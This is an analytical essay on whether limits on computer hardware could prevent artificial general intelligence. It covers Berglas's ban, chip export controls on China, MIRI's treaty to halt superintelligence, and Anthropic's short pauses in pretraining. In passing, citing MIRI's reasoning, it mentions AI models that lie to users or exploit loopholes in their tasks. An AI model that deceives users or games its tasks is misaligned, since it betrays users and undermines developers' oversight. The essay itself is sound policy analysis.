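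Berglas was not confident that people would come to fear thinking machines in time. Such machines had worried people in the 1960s and 1970s, but the worry faded once every desk had a computer that plainly did not think. He expected autonomous robots to bring it back, perhaps too late. The ban would be easiest to carry out while computers were still weak, which is also when the fewest people would see a need for it. By 2012 he thought progress in hardware might "have already pushed us over the line".

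Public concern had grown by the time his book came out in 2015. The publisher's description on Barnes & Noble mentions recent warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, but not a limit on hardware. In 2014, Berglas had written that he saw no reason for Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip at regular intervals, to end, and that an AGI would run on ever faster machines. It is unclear whether he had given up on the ban, since he could expect chips to keep improving and still want a law to stop it.

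## Whether a limit on hardware could work

Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report this in a footnote to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI that briefly describes his ban, but they do not give his reasons. The survey first came out in December 2014, so he had changed his mind before his book appeared.

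Others have since proposed their own hardware limits. Any such limit can work only if fast chips come from a few places, governments are willing to restrict them, inspectors can catch cheats, and the computers people keep are too weak to produce a superintelligence.

### Who makes fast chips

Berglas was right that nobody can make fast chips in a garage. As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty proposal points out, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply.

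The United States has used this concentration to keep China from getting the best chips and the machines that make them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. The research group Epoch AI, in its data centre directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026), puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Colossus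 2 would then have the equivalent of about 1.2 million.

Smuggling would not easily close the gap. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have as much memory as Nvidia. But Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Huawei's total computing power would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

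A change of policy could give China far more computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

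So chips are a bottleneck, but restricting them has had a modest effect on AI itself. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may be up to nine months behind, which is small compared with a 25-fold gap in hardware. Export controls are also an easier policy than Berglas's ban, because they restrict a rival's computers and leave a government free to build its own.

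### Whether governments would agree

Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a single country's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe, and note that global cooperation on nuclear disarmament and climate change has been very difficult. The first country to develop AGI could gain an immense economic and military advantage, so restraint by one country might encourage another to hurry. They cite the economist James Miller, who argued that a country losing the race might even launch a nuclear attack to stop the winner. He also thought most countries would break a treaty because they could easily develop AGI in secret. They also cite the researcher Carl Shulman, who was more hopeful. He thought the danger might make leaders cooperate more than usual, and that early AI systems could help inspect for violations.

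A limit on hardware might also come too late. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. AGI might then arrive before diplomats had finished negotiating.

Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation in general, but they class Berglas's ban as relinquishment, which they do not consider viable. They know of no general-purpose technology that people have given up permanently. China renounced seafaring in the 1400s and Japan renounced firearms in the 1600s, but China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. These reversals weaken Berglas's case less than they seem to, since he hoped to gain only a few decades or centuries. A better objection is that China and Japan each acted alone, whereas a limit on chips needs rivals to accept it together.

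Governments have taken only small steps so far. The White House has moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, welcomes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

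In MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

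### What inspectors could find

A common argument in the survey is that AGI is much harder to detect than nuclear weapons, which require substantial infrastructure to develop. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat this argument but also note that advanced research tends to require major investments, which even modest surveillance might reveal.

The size of today's data centres supports their second point. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for its computers and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch AI worked out its capacity from satellite images, its cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei. The images also show where builders demolished villages to make room. If outsiders can learn this much without visiting the site, no government could easily hide a project of that size.

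ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers. Small sites are much harder to find than large ones. Compliance with Berglas's limit would be the hardest of all to check, because a forbidden computer could be an old laptop in a cupboard. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

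### What the remaining computers could do

Existing machines may be powerful enough to run an AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite two estimates of the brain's capacity, 10¹⁴ operations per second by the roboticist Hans Moravec and 10¹⁷ by Bostrom. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. By these figures, Horinger alone has the computing power of 800 to 800,000 brains, although operations in a brain and in a chip are not strictly comparable.

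Better programs also make every computer more useful. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the amount of calculation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If it starts at C₀, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ.

Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing requirement about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would.

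Berglas would not restrict research, so his limit would weaken in the same way. By his estimate from speech, ten million of his permitted machines would match one brain. If the computation needed to run an AI fell to a third each year, as it does for training, a single permitted machine would be enough after about 15 years (3ᵗ = 10,000,000). The trend is unlikely to last that long, particularly on a machine with one megabyte of memory, but the calculation does not support his hope that a limit on hardware alone would last for centuries.

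Cogliati (2025), in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, proposes limits close to Berglas's. His standard computer would have 512 kibibytes of memory (about half a megabyte), perform 10 million operations per second and have one or two floppy-disk drives, which would keep it below his limit of 2 mebibytes for all storage. To enforce these limits, governments would close advanced chip factories. People who accepted licensing restrictions could use machines with a gibibyte (about a billion bytes) of memory, but not for AI research.

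He sets the limit so low because nobody knows where the danger starts. His upper bound is a simulation of a whole brain, which he thinks would need about a petabyte of storage, roughly 500 million times his 2-mebibyte limit. He would gladly exchange his own computer for a 1985 model if that removed the danger, but he expects other people to be hard to persuade.

A badly chosen limit might also mean that any AGI people manage to build is unethical. An ethical AGI has to work out which things other beings are using and leave them alone. An unethical AGI would be simpler without this ability, so it can probably run on weaker hardware. The problem would arise if the legal limit fell between what the two need.

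This argument does not show how wide the gap is, and it ignores how much the limit reduces the chance of any AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that without a limit there is a 90% chance of AGI and that nine in ten AGIs would be unethical. The chance of an unethical AGI is then 81%. If a limit in the gap cut the chance of AGI to 30%, the chance of an unethical AGI would also fall to 30%, even though every AGI would be unethical. The gap matters more to people who expect an ethical AGI to come first and protect everyone from the rest. Berglas does not expect that protection to last, so losing the chance of it would be a small loss to him.

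### MIRI's proposed halt

MIRI's approach has changed a great deal. In 2013 Yudkowsky wanted to work directly on making AI friendly, and in 2014 Sotala, then at MIRI, co-wrote the survey that dismissed relinquishment. MIRI now wants the United States and China to lead an international halt to superintelligence development.

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the total number of arithmetical operations used to train an AI. Training with more than 10²² operations would require approval and monitoring, and training with more than 10²⁴ would be banned. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the draft would forbid training new models on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

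Owners of more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, would have to move them to monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover a large university cluster but not home computers. It fits the limit on training fairly well, because 16 of them running flat out would take

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years, to reach the forbidden total.

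Falling computing requirements would soon undermine this arrangement. MIRI estimates that an H100 chip has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so 16 H100s equal 48 to 160 home computers. If efficiency tripled every year, one home computer could do the work of the whole cluster after about four years.

For this reason the draft also restricts research, which Berglas thought impossible. It covers research into methods that would greatly reduce the calculation needed for a superintelligence, and into faster or more efficient AI chips, which is the restriction closest to his ban. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the forbidden research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Such monitoring is plausible while progress depends on a small profession with access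 to large computers. It would be much harder if the small team Berglas described could build a superintelligence on ordinary computers.

MIRI's exemptions are far more generous than Berglas's and include self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and industrial automation. People would also keep their fast computers. MIRI also says much more about enforcement. The two governments would have to agree on major decisions, and a technical body would track chips from the factory onwards. If someone tried to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. A country could leave with a year's notice.

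MIRI's reasons also differ from Berglas's. Scher and colleagues argue that an automatic training process sets the billions or trillions of numbers inside a modern AI, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. They point to models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. If they are right, a single superintelligence with the wrong goals could destroy humanity even without competition among AIs. They would lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of solving such problems over many years, whereas Berglas's selection argument provides no condition for ending a limit.

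Berglas's harsher plan is safer in one respect. MIRI's plan would let monitored chips keep running, so a country that abandoned the agreement might build a superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues accept that if governments dismantled existing chips and the chip factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene.

They also say that governments need to act before AI can do much of the work of developing AI. After that, controlling training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control how people use existing models. This was already becoming a problem by September 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation.

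### Slowing research by weeks

Some developers have begun to slow parts of their own work. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

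The six-week delay probably gains very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones, and Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies may use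 for AI research. This is also a hardware limit, but it restricts one use of the machines rather than the machines themselves.

Slowing research while chip factories keep working would also increase the risk of what Sotala and Yampolskiy call a "hardware overhang", in which the software for AGI is developed late, when there are already enough cheap computers to run thousands or millions of copies at once. A limit on chips would reduce that risk.

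### The case against stopping

Amodei favours slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In his second essay he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The benefits matter to him partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

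He also thinks a pause has to come when researchers can use it. He argues that AI models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, and that trying would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Berglas wanted his limit while computers were still weak, when by this reasoning the extra time would have been least useful.

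A reader of StanislavKrym's post used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the case against one company stopping alone. If a careful company has an 80% chance of developing AI safely and its rivals have only a 60% chance, the careful company makes things worse by leaving the race. This holds only if the rivals would carry on regardless, which an international agreement is meant to prevent.

Others object that governments could abuse the authority an agreement would give them to track researchers and inspect computers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

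Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety will take. He expects it to take many years, and American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so he thinks the United States probably needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate one. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.
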